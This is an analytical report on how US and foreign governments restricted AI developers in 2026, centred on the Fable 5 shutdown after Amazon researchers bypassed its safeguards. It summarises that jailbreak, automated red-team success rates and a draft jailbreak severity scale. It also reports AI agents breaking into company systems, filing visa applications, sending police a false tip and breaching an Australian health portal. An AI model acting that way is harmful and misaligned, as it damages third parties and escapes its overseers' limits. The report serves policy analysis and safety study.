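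Anthropic said it tried the examples in Amazon's report on other models and found that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. It said all eight models it tested also reproduced the exploit demonstration, including Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. The Kimi K2.7 result is important because Kimi is an open Chinese model, so no American export order could keep it from foreign intelligence services.

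Anthropic ran these tests itself and published no transcripts or success rates. The tests also show only how hard Amazon's examples were. On harder code, Amazon's technique might have led Fable 5 to flaws that Opus 4.8 would miss.

Someone could settle this by trying the technique on Fable 5, with the original safeguards in place, using tasks that Mythos 5 usually completes and Opus 4.8 usually fails, such as the Firefox exploits. The officials would be right if Fable 5 completed many of them, and Anthropic would be right if the model completed few or none.

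CAISI was well placed to run that test. It reportedly found the safeguards "extraordinarily strong", but the public knows this only from Anthropic, which did not say when CAISI tested the original safeguards or whether it tried Amazon's technique on harder tasks. If Anthropic reported the verdict accurately, the Commerce Department's own testers thought highly of the safeguards whose failure had supposedly made the order necessary, though even very strong safeguards can have one weak spot.

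### The security experts' letter

Cybersecurity experts wrote to Lutnick and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, asking the government to lift the order. Stamos led the group, which grew to more than 100 people, according to SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*. They argued that the jailbreak had enabled only secure code review, which should not count as an offensive capability, and that other models could do the same. They also thought the order would hurt defenders more than attackers.

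The signatories also claimed that Mythos-class models were "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Anthropic's results contradict this, at least for exploitation. In a test on flaws in Google Chrome's JavaScript engine, Mythos 5 reached 78% of the possible steps towards a full exploit, while GPT-5.5 reached 34%. The signatories could still be right about Amazon's jailbreak, because it may not have unlocked that ability.

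Moussouris acknowledged that her fellow signatories had not yet read Amazon's report, so their letter does not independently confirm its findings. The letter is still useful as expert opinion on how defenders normally use AI.

flyingpenguin's *FreeFable Says the Mythos Monster They Sold You Is a Mouse*, a post on a security blog, accused some of the signatories of changing their story. It pointed out that four of them, including Moussouris, had also worked on an April paper that presented Mythos as the start of an age of AI-driven attacks. The blogger suggested that their alarm in April and their calm in June were both good for business. The two positions are not strictly contradictory, because AI hacking can be dangerous even if no single model is special, but the April paper did single out Mythos. The blogger also called the government's ban incoherent.

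Etay Maor of the security company Cato Networks gave a better reason for caution before the shutdown. He told SC Media that safeguards are "speed bumps rather than barricades", because the dangerous ability remains in the model and determined attackers will keep looking for a way in. Officials reportedly reasoned similarly that if American researchers could get round the safeguards, foreign adversaries could too. On this view, the fact that Amazon's researchers got round them in only two days matters more than what they obtained.

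This worry is reasonable, and the UK institute's experience supports it, but it is an argument against releasing any model that relies on safeguards to hide dangerous abilities. Officials already knew on 9 June that Fable 5 was such a model, and according to Anthropic, they did not object to its release.

### Scoring the flaw

AI companies had no agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak was. After the shutdown, Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft rates jailbreaks from level 0 (informational) to level 4 (critical), with each level several times as serious as the one below. Assessors add up scores on four criteria to get the level. They can raise it if they think the score understates the danger, but they cannot lower it. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing beyond their existing tools is rated 0 without further scoring.

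The table applies the draft to each side's account of the flaw. The ratings are approximate, since officials gave few details.

| Criterion | Anthropic's and Moussouris's account | Officials' account |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain: how far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools? | None, because weaker models did the same | Very high, because it opened Mythos 5's full abilities |
| Breadth: how many kinds of attack does it help with? | Low: a few simple flaws and one exploit demonstration | High: full abilities would cover many kinds |
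| Ease of weaponization: how little work turns it into an attack? | Low: several manual steps | Unclear |
| Discoverability: how easily can an attacker learn the technique? | Low: Amazon reported it privately | High: six companies found a way through within three days |
| Result | Level 0 | Probably level 3 or 4 |

The number of companies that found the bypass affects the flaw's score only if the bypass gave attackers a new capability. If six companies did find it within three days, but it unlocked only what Kimi K2.7 could already do, the flaw would still be at level 0. If only Amazon found it, after slow manual work, but it unlocked Mythos 5's skill at writing exploits, the flaw would score above 0, perhaps well above.

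Anthropic had an obvious interest in a scale that works this way. The scale also stops at zero gain, so it gives no weight to the possibility that a jailbreak that is harmless today may be the first step towards a dangerous one. The UK institute began by getting answers to single questions, and about two days later it had the model taking several malicious steps.

The other objection is that the score depends on what else is available. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw discovered in 2021. A jailbroken model that found it before anyone else would have scored high, but one that finds it now scores zero, because every scanner detects it. That makes sense for an old bug. But if several companies had released dangerously permissive models, a jailbreak that made Fable 5 just as dangerous would also score zero.

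Neither objection supports the officials' claim that the bypass had already unlocked Mythos 5's full abilities. On the public evidence, Amazon obtained only what was available elsewhere, so the flaw alone did not justify withdrawing the model. That conclusion could change if unpublished results from the other five companies show Fable 5 doing something that only a Mythos model can do.

### The repair and its cost

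Moussouris predicted that no one could meaningfully fix the behaviour, and that trying to would only make the model worse for defenders. She was wrong about the first part if the new classifier blocks over 99% of attempts, as Anthropic reports. The company says the few that get through may produce answers too vague to help an attacker.

A 99% block rate can still let a persistent attacker through. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who made 100 attempts would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99^100). In practice the attempts would not be independent, and a long run of blocked requests should attract attention. Anthropic keeps all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, partly to spot attacks spread over many requests. The 99% figure also measures only how well the classifier blocks the technique Amazon reported, not how well it blocks other jailbreaks.

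Moussouris was right about the downside. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that within days of the relaunch, users complained that coding tasks had become more restricted and that the model would not answer basic biology questions. Anthropic acknowledged the coding problem and promised to improve the classifier. It did not say how many more harmless requests the model now refuses, so outsiders cannot tell whether blocking a low-risk technique was worth the added refusals.

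### Later tests of the safeguards

Outside tests have generally found Fable 5 harder to break than other models, but still breakable. In June, before the new classifier, AI4I (2026), an Italian research institute, used an attacker model to test Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. Simple disguises for harmful requests almost never worked. The most effective method, which revised its prompts in response to the model's answers, succeeded on at most 6.1% of harmful aims with Fable 5 and 11.5% with Opus 4.8. Fable 5 still gave 702 confirmed harmful answers, in every category of harm, and the attacker usually needed only one or two revisions. AI4I concluded that even the best-protected models "remain reliably breakable under sustained automated pressure".

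The overall rate covers many harms besides hacking. Intrinsec, a security company, looked at cybersecurity separately and reported that no attack got Fable 5 to produce malware or an exploit. The model was much weaker against requests for phishing messages and ransom notes, which need persuasive writing more than technical skill. The ban on foreign access seemed excessive to Intrinsec.

By August, with the new classifier in place, Fable 5 had entered at the top of a regular model ranking for both security and capability, according to F5's *Capability is closing the open-closed gap. Security is not* (2026). F5 sells security products, and its ranking covers resistance to attack in general, so the ranking is only indirect evidence about the flaw Amazon found.

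Anthropic later relaxed the restriction closest to the one Amazon's researchers had bypassed. It now lets a successor model, Fable 5.1, look for vulnerabilities in source code, though the model's system card describes safeguards meant to block the same risky exchanges as before.

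## Were other AI developers treated the same way?

If the flaw in Fable 5 was too small to explain the shutdown by itself, officials may have treated Anthropic more harshly than they would have another company. The closest comparison is OpenAI. Two weeks after the Fable 5 order, the White House asked OpenAI to limit its own new model, GPT-5.6, and most of the federal measures that followed applied to both companies. Unlike that request, the Fable 5 order was backed by criminal penalties.

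### What a fair comparison needs

Governments can have good reasons to treat two companies differently, so comparing their treatment is useful only if the companies were alike in the ways that matter. Their models should be about equally capable, because officials have more reason to restrict a model that can do more damage. There should be similar evidence of danger, such as a reported jailbreak. The companies should have responded similarly to official warnings, since a developer that agrees to pause a release makes an order unnecessary. The cases should also come from the same period, because US policy on frontier models changed so quickly in 2026 that officials might have ignored a model in April that they would have restricted in June.

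British testers found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.5, that was worse than anything publicly known about Amazon's technique for Fable 5, yet US officials are not known to have restricted GPT-5.5. This contrast can misleadingly suggest favouritism. Mythos 5 was much better than GPT-5.5 at writing exploits, so GPT-5.5 is comparable to Fable 5 in its weak safeguards but not in its capability.

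No other AI developer is a good comparison for Anthropic in the Pentagon dispute. OpenAI got its agreement after accepting the "all lawful purposes" wording that Anthropic had refused, so the two companies behaved differently on the point in dispute. A supplier that refused the wording but never criticised the Pentagon in public would help show whether the refusal or the criticism mattered more, but none is publicly known.

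### The request to limit GPT-5.6

The White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners at first, according to a source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios called it the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Lutnick, who had signed the Fable 5 order, discussed GPT-5.6 with Altman on 24 June. He wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

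The same source said officials stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability, and that this now happened to "models of that caliber". OpenAI's own results partly support the comparison. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company's strongest version was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws, while producing about a third as much output. But Mythos Preview was Anthropic's April model, and the June order covered its successor, Mythos 5. OpenAI also said that in tests on Firefox and Chromium, the open-source basis of Google Chrome, GPT-5.6 Sol found bugs and some building blocks of an exploit but did not build a complete, working exploit by itself. GPT-5.6 was probably close enough to Mythos 5 to worry the same officials, but the published results do not show that it was equally dangerous.

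Officials also had less evidence of weak safeguards in GPT-5.6 than in Fable 5. They had a report of a bypass in Fable 5, but the source gave only GPT-5.6's abilities as the reason for the request. OpenAI said its automated search for universal jailbreaks had used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours of computing on A100 chips, a common AI processor. That figure measures effort, so it is weak evidence of how well the safeguards worked.

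Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI had been showing it to officials for about a month, and Altman had met with the White House in early June, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). A source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic had also notified officials before its launch. The clearest difference in conduct was that OpenAI agreed when officials asked for a restriction, while Anthropic kept its models running.

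OpenAI complained publicly, writing that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", because the process kept the best tools from users and cyber defenders. Officials evidently tolerated mild criticism from a company that was doing what they asked.

The preview began on 26 June with about 20 companies and covered all three versions of GPT-5.6, including the cheapest. OpenAI said only that it had told the government about the partners' participation. However, *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that Altman told staff officials would be "approving access customer by customer". Axios also described the partners as government-approved, and reported that OpenAI had expected to stagger the release, but not with such severe limits.

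The limits ended about two weeks later. According to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval*, OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 to the public by 9 July, after a review by CAISI that also involved Lutnick, Bessent and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. OpenAI called the talks a "collaborative back and forth". Altman said the company had made "many changes" and sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions.

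The controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lasted only a few days longer. On the day OpenAI's preview began, Lutnick cleared Mythos 5 for more than 100 American organisations, so more organisations were then allowed to use Anthropic's restricted model than OpenAI's. The order was still much more disruptive than the request. OpenAI had to delay a product that nobody had bought yet, whereas Anthropic disabled two released models for all customers (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*).

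### Control over early access

The White House's role grew in July. CNBC reported on 17 July, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the administration was now deciding which organisations could get early access to new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the government had to approve the partner lists for Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's similar programme, Daybreak. The government's side of the arrangement is called Gold Eagle.

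The White House said participation was "voluntary", but CNBC's sources disagreed. Choosing a model's first users is a narrower power than approving its public release. No published rule requires a lab to submit its list of first users, but a lab might hesitate to decline so soon after the Fable 5 order.

Constantin writes that the labs had previously chosen their own partners. That was only partly true of Anthropic, because officials had approved a list of Glasswing organisations before Fable 5 came out. The July change therefore brought OpenAI under a form of control that Anthropic had already faced.

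Anthropic still had more to lose by leaving the arrangement. When Lutnick lifted the export controls, he wrote that Commerce could reimpose them if circumstances changed or the company failed to meet its commitments (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Those commitments included working with the government on protocols for future models. OpenAI has not disclosed a similar letter.

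### The Federal Trade Commission's investigation

The FTC confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating leading American AI labs and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities. It had opened the investigation before an unreleased OpenAI model went rogue, according to *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026). CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that the investigation began in the summer.

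On 14 October the FTC sent civil investigative demands to both OpenAI and Anthropic. Each demand was more than 50 pages long and asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to a source in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). The source also said that the FTC planned to send demands to outside AI organisations and to make top executives testify.

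The FTC's interest in marketing could give it an ordinary reason to look closely at Anthropic, which advertises its safety work more than most.

*FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI promised to "engage constructively", while press reports carried no statement from Anthropic. The same day, eight states sued OpenAI under consumer-protection laws, alleging that it had misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot. The state lawsuits are not evidence of the Trump administration's motives, but they mean that Anthropic was not the only lab in legal trouble over its safety claims.

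In the latest reported step, the FTC demanded on 26 October that Anthropic executives testify. Anthropic had published its filing for a public share sale the same day. In the filing, it warned of "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" and said that it might face enforcement that similar rivals did not (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). Companies list risks like this partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, so the warning is not independent evidence of unfair treatment.

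The testimony demands are weak support for the warning, though Curi (2026) wrote in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that they appeared to confirm it. An FTC spokesperson told her that people at other AI companies had received such demands too, and eleven days earlier her source had described the plan to question executives. Anthropic was the only company the agency named when it confirmed the demands, and it did so on the day Anthropic was pitching to investors. That is more striking, but the spokesperson may have been answering a question about Anthropic.

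### Responses to the companies' safety incidents

At least four American developers had to admit in 2026 that their models had misbehaved outside the company. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests (*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, September 2026). CNN reported a similar case at Meta (*An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, August 2026), and the Indian Express reported that Google's model had entered three companies' systems (*Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI*, September 2026). OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by 16 October, according to Fortune (*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...*, October 2026). Australia responded separately to an OpenAI agent's breach of a government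 health portal.

The administration first responded with a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which six AI companies signed on 29 September (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord also included protections against models gaining unintended access to systems (The Straits Times, 2026, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*). The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

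The tone changed within two weeks. On 8 October Anthropic told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through a public web form, one in May and 19 in August. The department had not processed any of them, and an official said the model had not hacked or compromised the department's systems. Police in Philadelphia said an Anthropic model had also sent them a false tip about a murder.

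The White House's new Super Intelligence Force responded the next day. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) includes its full statement. The task force described the incidents as "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems" and told Anthropic to be open with the public and help anyone it had harmed. It also told all AI companies to report and repair such incidents immediately, and said this was "not optional".

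Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, called the directive a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over AI developers. Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, also noted that the task force did not say how it would enforce the duty or punish a company that ignored it.

The word "fraudulent" was harsh, since fraud normally means deliberate deception and nothing public suggests that anyone at Anthropic wanted the model to file the applications. Filling in a public form is also less serious, technically, than breaking into a company's network, which models from three developers had already done. One of the task force's leaders, Emil Michael, is the Pentagon official who wrote the risk memo against Anthropic in March.

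There are more innocent explanations for the strong reaction. The task force was new, so it could not have responded to most of the earlier incidents. This time the models had also misused the government's own systems and wasted police time. And the task force imposed the reporting duty on every AI company, which suggests it was not trying to punish Anthropic alone.

Google and Meta have the same duty to report, but as of 26 October, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only AI companies known to have received the FTC's document demands. The agency said it would send more. If the FTC was more lenient with any companies, it was with Google and Meta, possibly because OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed more incidents.

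### The measures side by side

The table lists the main federal measures of 2026. It includes the Pentagon's designation, even though no other company has faced one like it.

| Developer | Trigger | Measure | Legal force | Notice | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (March) | Refusal of a contract clause, or public criticism; the courts disagree | Supply-chain-risk designation | Binding | Threat on 24 February; formal notice only after the decision | FASCSA designation still in force in November |
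| Anthropic (June) | Reported bypass of Fable 5's safeguards; stated risk of foreign military use | Worldwide licence requirement for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Binding, with criminal penalties | Hours; the two sides dispute how many | 18 days; 14 for some Mythos 5 users |
| OpenAI (June) | "Mythos-like" ability of GPT-5.6 | Launch limited to about 20 partners | Request | About a month of talks, though the severity surprised OpenAI | About 13 days |
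| Anthropic and OpenAI (July) | Abilities of new models; no particular incident reported | Government approval of early-access partners | Voluntary, according to the White House; sources disagree | Not public | No reported end |
| All AI companies (October) | Anthropic's disclosure of misuse of government systems | Duty to report and repair incidents | Declared mandatory; no stated penalty | None; effective at once | Open-ended |
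| Anthropic and OpenAI (October) | Possible consumer-protection violations | FTC demands for documents | Binding, through a court if necessary | FTC confirmed its investigation two weeks earlier | No reported end |
| Anthropic and unnamed others (October) | Same investigation | FTC demands for testimony | Binding, through a court if necessary | Press report of the plan 11 days earlier | No reported end |

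### Was Anthropic singled out?

Anthropic is the only developer in the table that received a binding restriction on selling or supplying its models, and it received two. This is weaker evidence of unequal treatment than it seems, because in June officials first asked both OpenAI and Anthropic for a restriction and issued an order only after Anthropic did not agree. The difference in time is harder to explain. OpenAI had a month of discussions about GPT-5.6, while Anthropic says it had 90 minutes to withdraw Fable 5. Officials could argue that they had more time to discuss GPT-5.6 because it was unreleased, whereas Fable 5 was already public and every hour of access added to the risk.

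Some officials were also openly hostile to Anthropic. Two days after the export order, a Pentagon official posted that the department had "kicked Anthropic out of our building—forever" and that each day proved the decision right, according to Fortune (2026). Trump attacked Amodei again in September, calling him a "perfect little angel". These remarks show that hostility continued beyond the contract dispute, but not that it influenced Lutnick, whose department issued the export order.

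The GPT-5.6 request is the best evidence that officials did not single out Anthropic. They limited a rival's model for almost as long, without a reported jailbreak, and would have had little reason to do so if they had cared only about punishing Anthropic. Axios concluded that Anthropic was "no longer being singled out", which leaves open how officials had treated it two weeks earlier.

However, the two cases are not independent. OpenAI agreed to the request after seeing the government force its main competitor to shut down two models in an afternoon, so its agreement cannot show whether officials would have treated it more leniently than Anthropic if it had refused. Officials may also have restricted GPT-5.6 partly to answer the charge that they were singling out Anthropic, though no reporting supports this. But according to Axios' source, OpenAI was already cooperating on GPT-5.6 before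 the Fable 5 shutdown, so fear of a similar order cannot explain all of its behaviour.

Fable 5 was public, had a reported bypass and came from a company that resisted, while GPT-5.6 was unreleased, had no reported bypass and came from a company that complied. Two restricted launches are too few to separate the effects of these differences. Officials could have produced this pattern by applying one standard to all powerful models or by having less patience with a company they disliked.

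Test results would help distinguish these explanations. If CAISI had put GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and Mythos 5 through the same tests, the scores would show whether officials applied the same threshold to all three models or a lower one to Anthropic's. Four House members raised this point in June, but Commerce does not appear to have published any such scores.

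## How have governments outside the United States restricted single AI developers?

Italy's data-protection authority cut off ChatGPT in March 2023, more than three years before the US order against Fable 5. Governments in Europe, Asia and Australia have since acted against DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, and against Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI. Australia has also had to respond to an OpenAI agent that broke into a government health portal. Most of these governments were enforcing laws on privacy or illegal content, so their cases only partly resemble the American ones. But they also had to decide how much to explain and whether to hold rivals to the same standard.

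### Italy and ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later the president of Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily barred OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gave the authority that power. An emergency procedure let the president issue the order before the rest of the board ratified it on 8 April.

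The breach was only one of his reasons. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024), a later decision in the same case, records that the authority was also concerned about the data used to train OpenAI's models, ChatGPT's false statements about real people, and the lack of an age check on a service meant for users over 13.

The order took effect as soon as OpenAI received it and gave the company 20 days to respond, according to IRIS Merlin, a European legal database. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and offered to cooperate. Sam Altman wrote that the company would "of course defer" to the Italian government, The Decoder (2023) reported.

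OpenAI's managers met the authority's board by video on 5 April. Six days later, Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) set nine conditions. The ban would end once OpenAI met the first seven, which were due by 30 April. OpenAI had to explain publicly how it trained its models, including to people who had never used ChatGPT. It had to let people object to the use of their data and have false information about them corrected or deleted. It also had to ask Italian users their age and stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data. The other two conditions, a plan for stricter age checks and an information campaign in the Italian media, had later deadlines. ChatGPT returned on 28 April, when OpenAI told Fortune (2023) that it had "addressed or clarified" the issues.

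The ban shows little sign of a political motive. The authority is independent of the government, and Matteo Salvini, a cabinet minister who led one of the ruling parties, publicly called the ban "disproportionate" and "hypocritical", arguing that practically every online service raises privacy issues (iTnews Asia, *Italian minister says country's ban on ChatGPT is excessive*). Lawyers had more specific objections. Carlo Blengino, in a message quoted by Benedetto (2023), complained that the president had not explained why the matter was too urgent to wait for his colleagues. Pollicino and De Gregorio (2023), in *The lessons learned from Italy's ban of ChatGPT*, questioned whether the ban was effective or proportionate and raised concerns about the lack of coordination between European regulators.

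Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) credits the ban with OpenAI's privacy notice, opt-out from training and age checks. OpenAI might have introduced some of these eventually, but it did so within weeks of receiving a list of required changes.

In its final decision, on 2 November 2024, the authority fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month media campaign. It found that the company had failed to report the March 2023 breach, had trained its models without a proper legal basis, had told people too little about that training, and had launched without age checks. It also penalised OpenAI for not running the information campaign it had ordered in 2023. The Court of Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 while it considered the case, and annulled the whole decision a year later.

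The judge in Tribunale di Roma (2026) overturned the fine only because the wrong authority had decided the case. Under the GDPR, a company with a base in the EU answers mainly to the regulator of that country. OpenAI had no EU base when it launched ChatGPT, so any national authority could act against it. But on 15 February 2024, about three weeks after the Italian authority opened formal proceedings, the Irish regulator recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its EU base. The Italian authority argued that it could still punish violations that had ended before then, but the judge held that it should have sent the whole case to Ireland because it had not yet reached a final decision. She didn't consider OpenAI's nine other objections, so the court never ruled on whether the company had broken the law or whether the fine was too high.

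Christakis and Monga (2026), in *Establish, Then Escape?*, doubt that the Irish regulator can punish conduct that ended before OpenAI had a base in Ireland. If they are right, no authority can punish that conduct. PPC Land (2026) reported in June that the Italian authority could still appeal the judgment to the country's highest court. The judgment did not affect the 2023 ban, which had ended long before.

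Regulators later questioned how OpenAI's rivals used personal data, mostly through Ireland's regulator and without shutting down a chatbot. According to Cross-Border Data Forum, Meta agreed in June 2024 to pause its plans to train AI on Europeans' public posts, and resumed almost a year later with more safeguards. In August 2024 the Irish regulator asked a court to stop X, Musk's social network, from using Europeans' public posts to train Grok, and X agreed to stop permanently.

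### DeepSeek

DeepSeek's chatbot became one of the world's most downloaded apps in January 2025. The company told users in its privacy policy that it stored their data in China. On 28 January, Italy's data protection authority asked DeepSeek what data it collected and why. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January, the authority called this reply completely insufficient and ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data. The ban was still in force in March 2026, according to Cross-Border Data Forum, which attributes it to DeepSeek's failure to engage with the GDPR.

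South Korea raised similar complaints but soon let the app return. DeepSeek admitted that it had not fully considered Korean privacy law, appointed a local representative and, in mid-February 2025, suspended new downloads at the privacy regulator's suggestion. People who already had the app could keep using it. The regulator later found that DeepSeek had sent users' prompts, without their consent, to a cloud company linked to ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent. Downloads resumed on 28 April, after DeepSeek revised its privacy policy. DeepSeek's different responses in the two countries are a likelier reason than its nationality for why only Italy kept the ban.

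The privacy concerns had a factual basis. Besides the Korean findings, researchers at the security company Wiz discovered in January 2025 that DeepSeek had left a database containing chat histories open to anyone on the internet.

Nationality mattered too, partly for legal reasons. Companies can send personal data freely from the EU only to places whose privacy protection the European Commission considers adequate. The Commission has approved transfers to participating American companies but not to China. In June 2025 Berlin's data-protection commissioner reported DeepSeek's app to Apple and Google as illegal content because of its transfers to China. But the EU's highest court has also twice struck down agreements on transfers to the United States because of surveillance by US agencies.

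Christakis and Monga write that DeepSeek has no EU base and therefore no lead regulator, so about a dozen European authorities are investigating it in parallel. They warn that under the Rome judgment, the company could escape all those cases by getting an EU base recognised just before the first fine.

Other governments stopped only their own staff from using DeepSeek. Taiwan did so at the end of January 2025, citing national security. On 4 February Australia ordered its agencies to remove DeepSeek from government systems and devices, after a threat assessment found an unacceptable security risk. China's foreign ministry accused governments of politicising trade and technology. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, called his government's approach "country-agnostic". But TikTok, which Australia had banned from government devices in 2023, and software from the Russian company Kaspersky,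 which it banned later in February 2025, also came from companies with ties to countries Australia distrusts.

The security concern may still be sincere despite that pattern. Chinese law requires companies to help the state's intelligence services, so a company's location is relevant to the risk. But DeepSeek could do little to get such a ban lifted, short of leaving China, whereas it could answer a complaint about its privacy policy by rewriting the policy, as it did in South Korea. Commercial rivalry seems a weaker explanation, at least in Italy and Australia, which have no leading chatbot of their own to protect, though both are American allies.

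None of these measures could withdraw DeepSeek's models, because anyone can download them and run them on a private server without sending prompts to China. A ban on the app therefore makes sense if officials are worried about data, but it would do little to contain a dangerous model.

### Grok

In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could post a photograph of a real person and tell Grok to undress them. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more. This is a rough estimate that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, extrapolated from a sample.

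Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January 2026, and Malaysia followed a day later. Both countries have general laws against obscene material online, and both gave their reasons publicly. Indonesia's digital minister called sexual deepfakes a serious violation of human rights. Malaysia's communications regulator said it had sent X and xAI two notices that month, and that the companies' replies relied mainly on users to report abuse. Malaysia restored access on 23 January, after X added safeguards. Indonesia restored it on 1 February, after X described its new measures in a letter, but officials warned they would block Grok again if the violations resumed.

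X had at first put the responsibility on its users, warning that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, according to a statement quoted in Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). Later in January it limited image generation to paying subscribers and then announced technical restrictions on editing pictures of real people. But Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reported in June that *Wired* had found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician still available on Grok's own website. SpaceX, the Musk company that now owns xAI, told investors that Grok's legal risks could exceed €460 million.

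Britain's regulator moved more slowly than the two Asian governments. Ofcom (2026) contacted X on 5 January and a week later opened a formal investigation into whether the company had done enough to prevent and remove illegal images. It could not investigate how xAI's separate Grok service created such images. The Online Safety Act covers what users share with one another and what search services find, but generally not what a chatbot shows one person in private, unless it is pornographic. Ofcom also played down seeking a court order to block X, describing the legal bar as high because of the effect on free expression.

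Ofcom has since narrowed the case. Its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) reports that some accounts without age verification could see pornography on X, a problem not directly related to Grok. X fixed this at once, and on 14 October Ofcom set aside its inquiry into child-protection duties without making a finding. The main question, about illegal images, remains open, and a fine could reach 10% of worldwide revenue. Britain's data-protection regulator is separately investigating X and xAI.

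The EU opened its own case on 26 January. The European Commission is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of building Grok into its network, as the Digital Services Act requires of very large platforms (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok, and that one classed the spread of child abuse material as a low risk. The Commission had not reached a decision by early December.

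Musk accused the British government of looking for an excuse for censorship. American officials had already made a similar complaint about Europe. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million in an earlier case about matters such as its paid verification badges, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the fine an attack on American technology companies and the American people. The suspicion isn't absurd, because Musk is a political figure who has quarrelled with several European governments.

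The evidence does not support the claim of a vendetta against X well. Indonesia and Malaysia acted first and most severely, and neither was involved in the dispute over speech between Washington and Europe. The Commission has also pursued X's competitors under the same law, the Digital Services Act. It made a preliminary finding against TikTok in November (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*), and *Brussels charges Meta over scam ads on Facebook and Instagram* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported another against Meta on 3 December. Neither case involves sexual deepfakes, so they are better evidence against a vendetta in the Commission's general enforcement of the Act than in its treatment of Grok. Rubio's broader charge is harder to test, because most of the largest platforms in Europe are American and any strict enforcement will fall mainly on them.

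Regulators also treated other services as part of the problem. The Italian authority warned users of services such as Grok, ChatGPT and Clothoff, an app for undressing people in photographs (Garante Privacy, 2026). But regulators focused most on X, while much of the harm happens elsewhere. For *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites and found that about one in six women in the European Parliament were depicted in sexual deepfakes or associated with them. They conclude that most such material is on small, often offshore sites that the EU's strictest duties do not cover. X was still an obvious priority because Grok made the images on request and posted them where millions of people could see them.

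General rules came next. On 6 February it became illegal in Britain to create such an image of someone without consent, or to ask for one. An EU ban on AI tools that digitally undress people, which applies to every developer, took effect in the first week of December. In August the Commission placed ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act's stricter rules for very large services, as Law360's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox ID'd For Extra EU Digital Safeguards* reported.

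### Australia and the Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". By November, as the headline indicates, his government was preparing tougher rules for AI.

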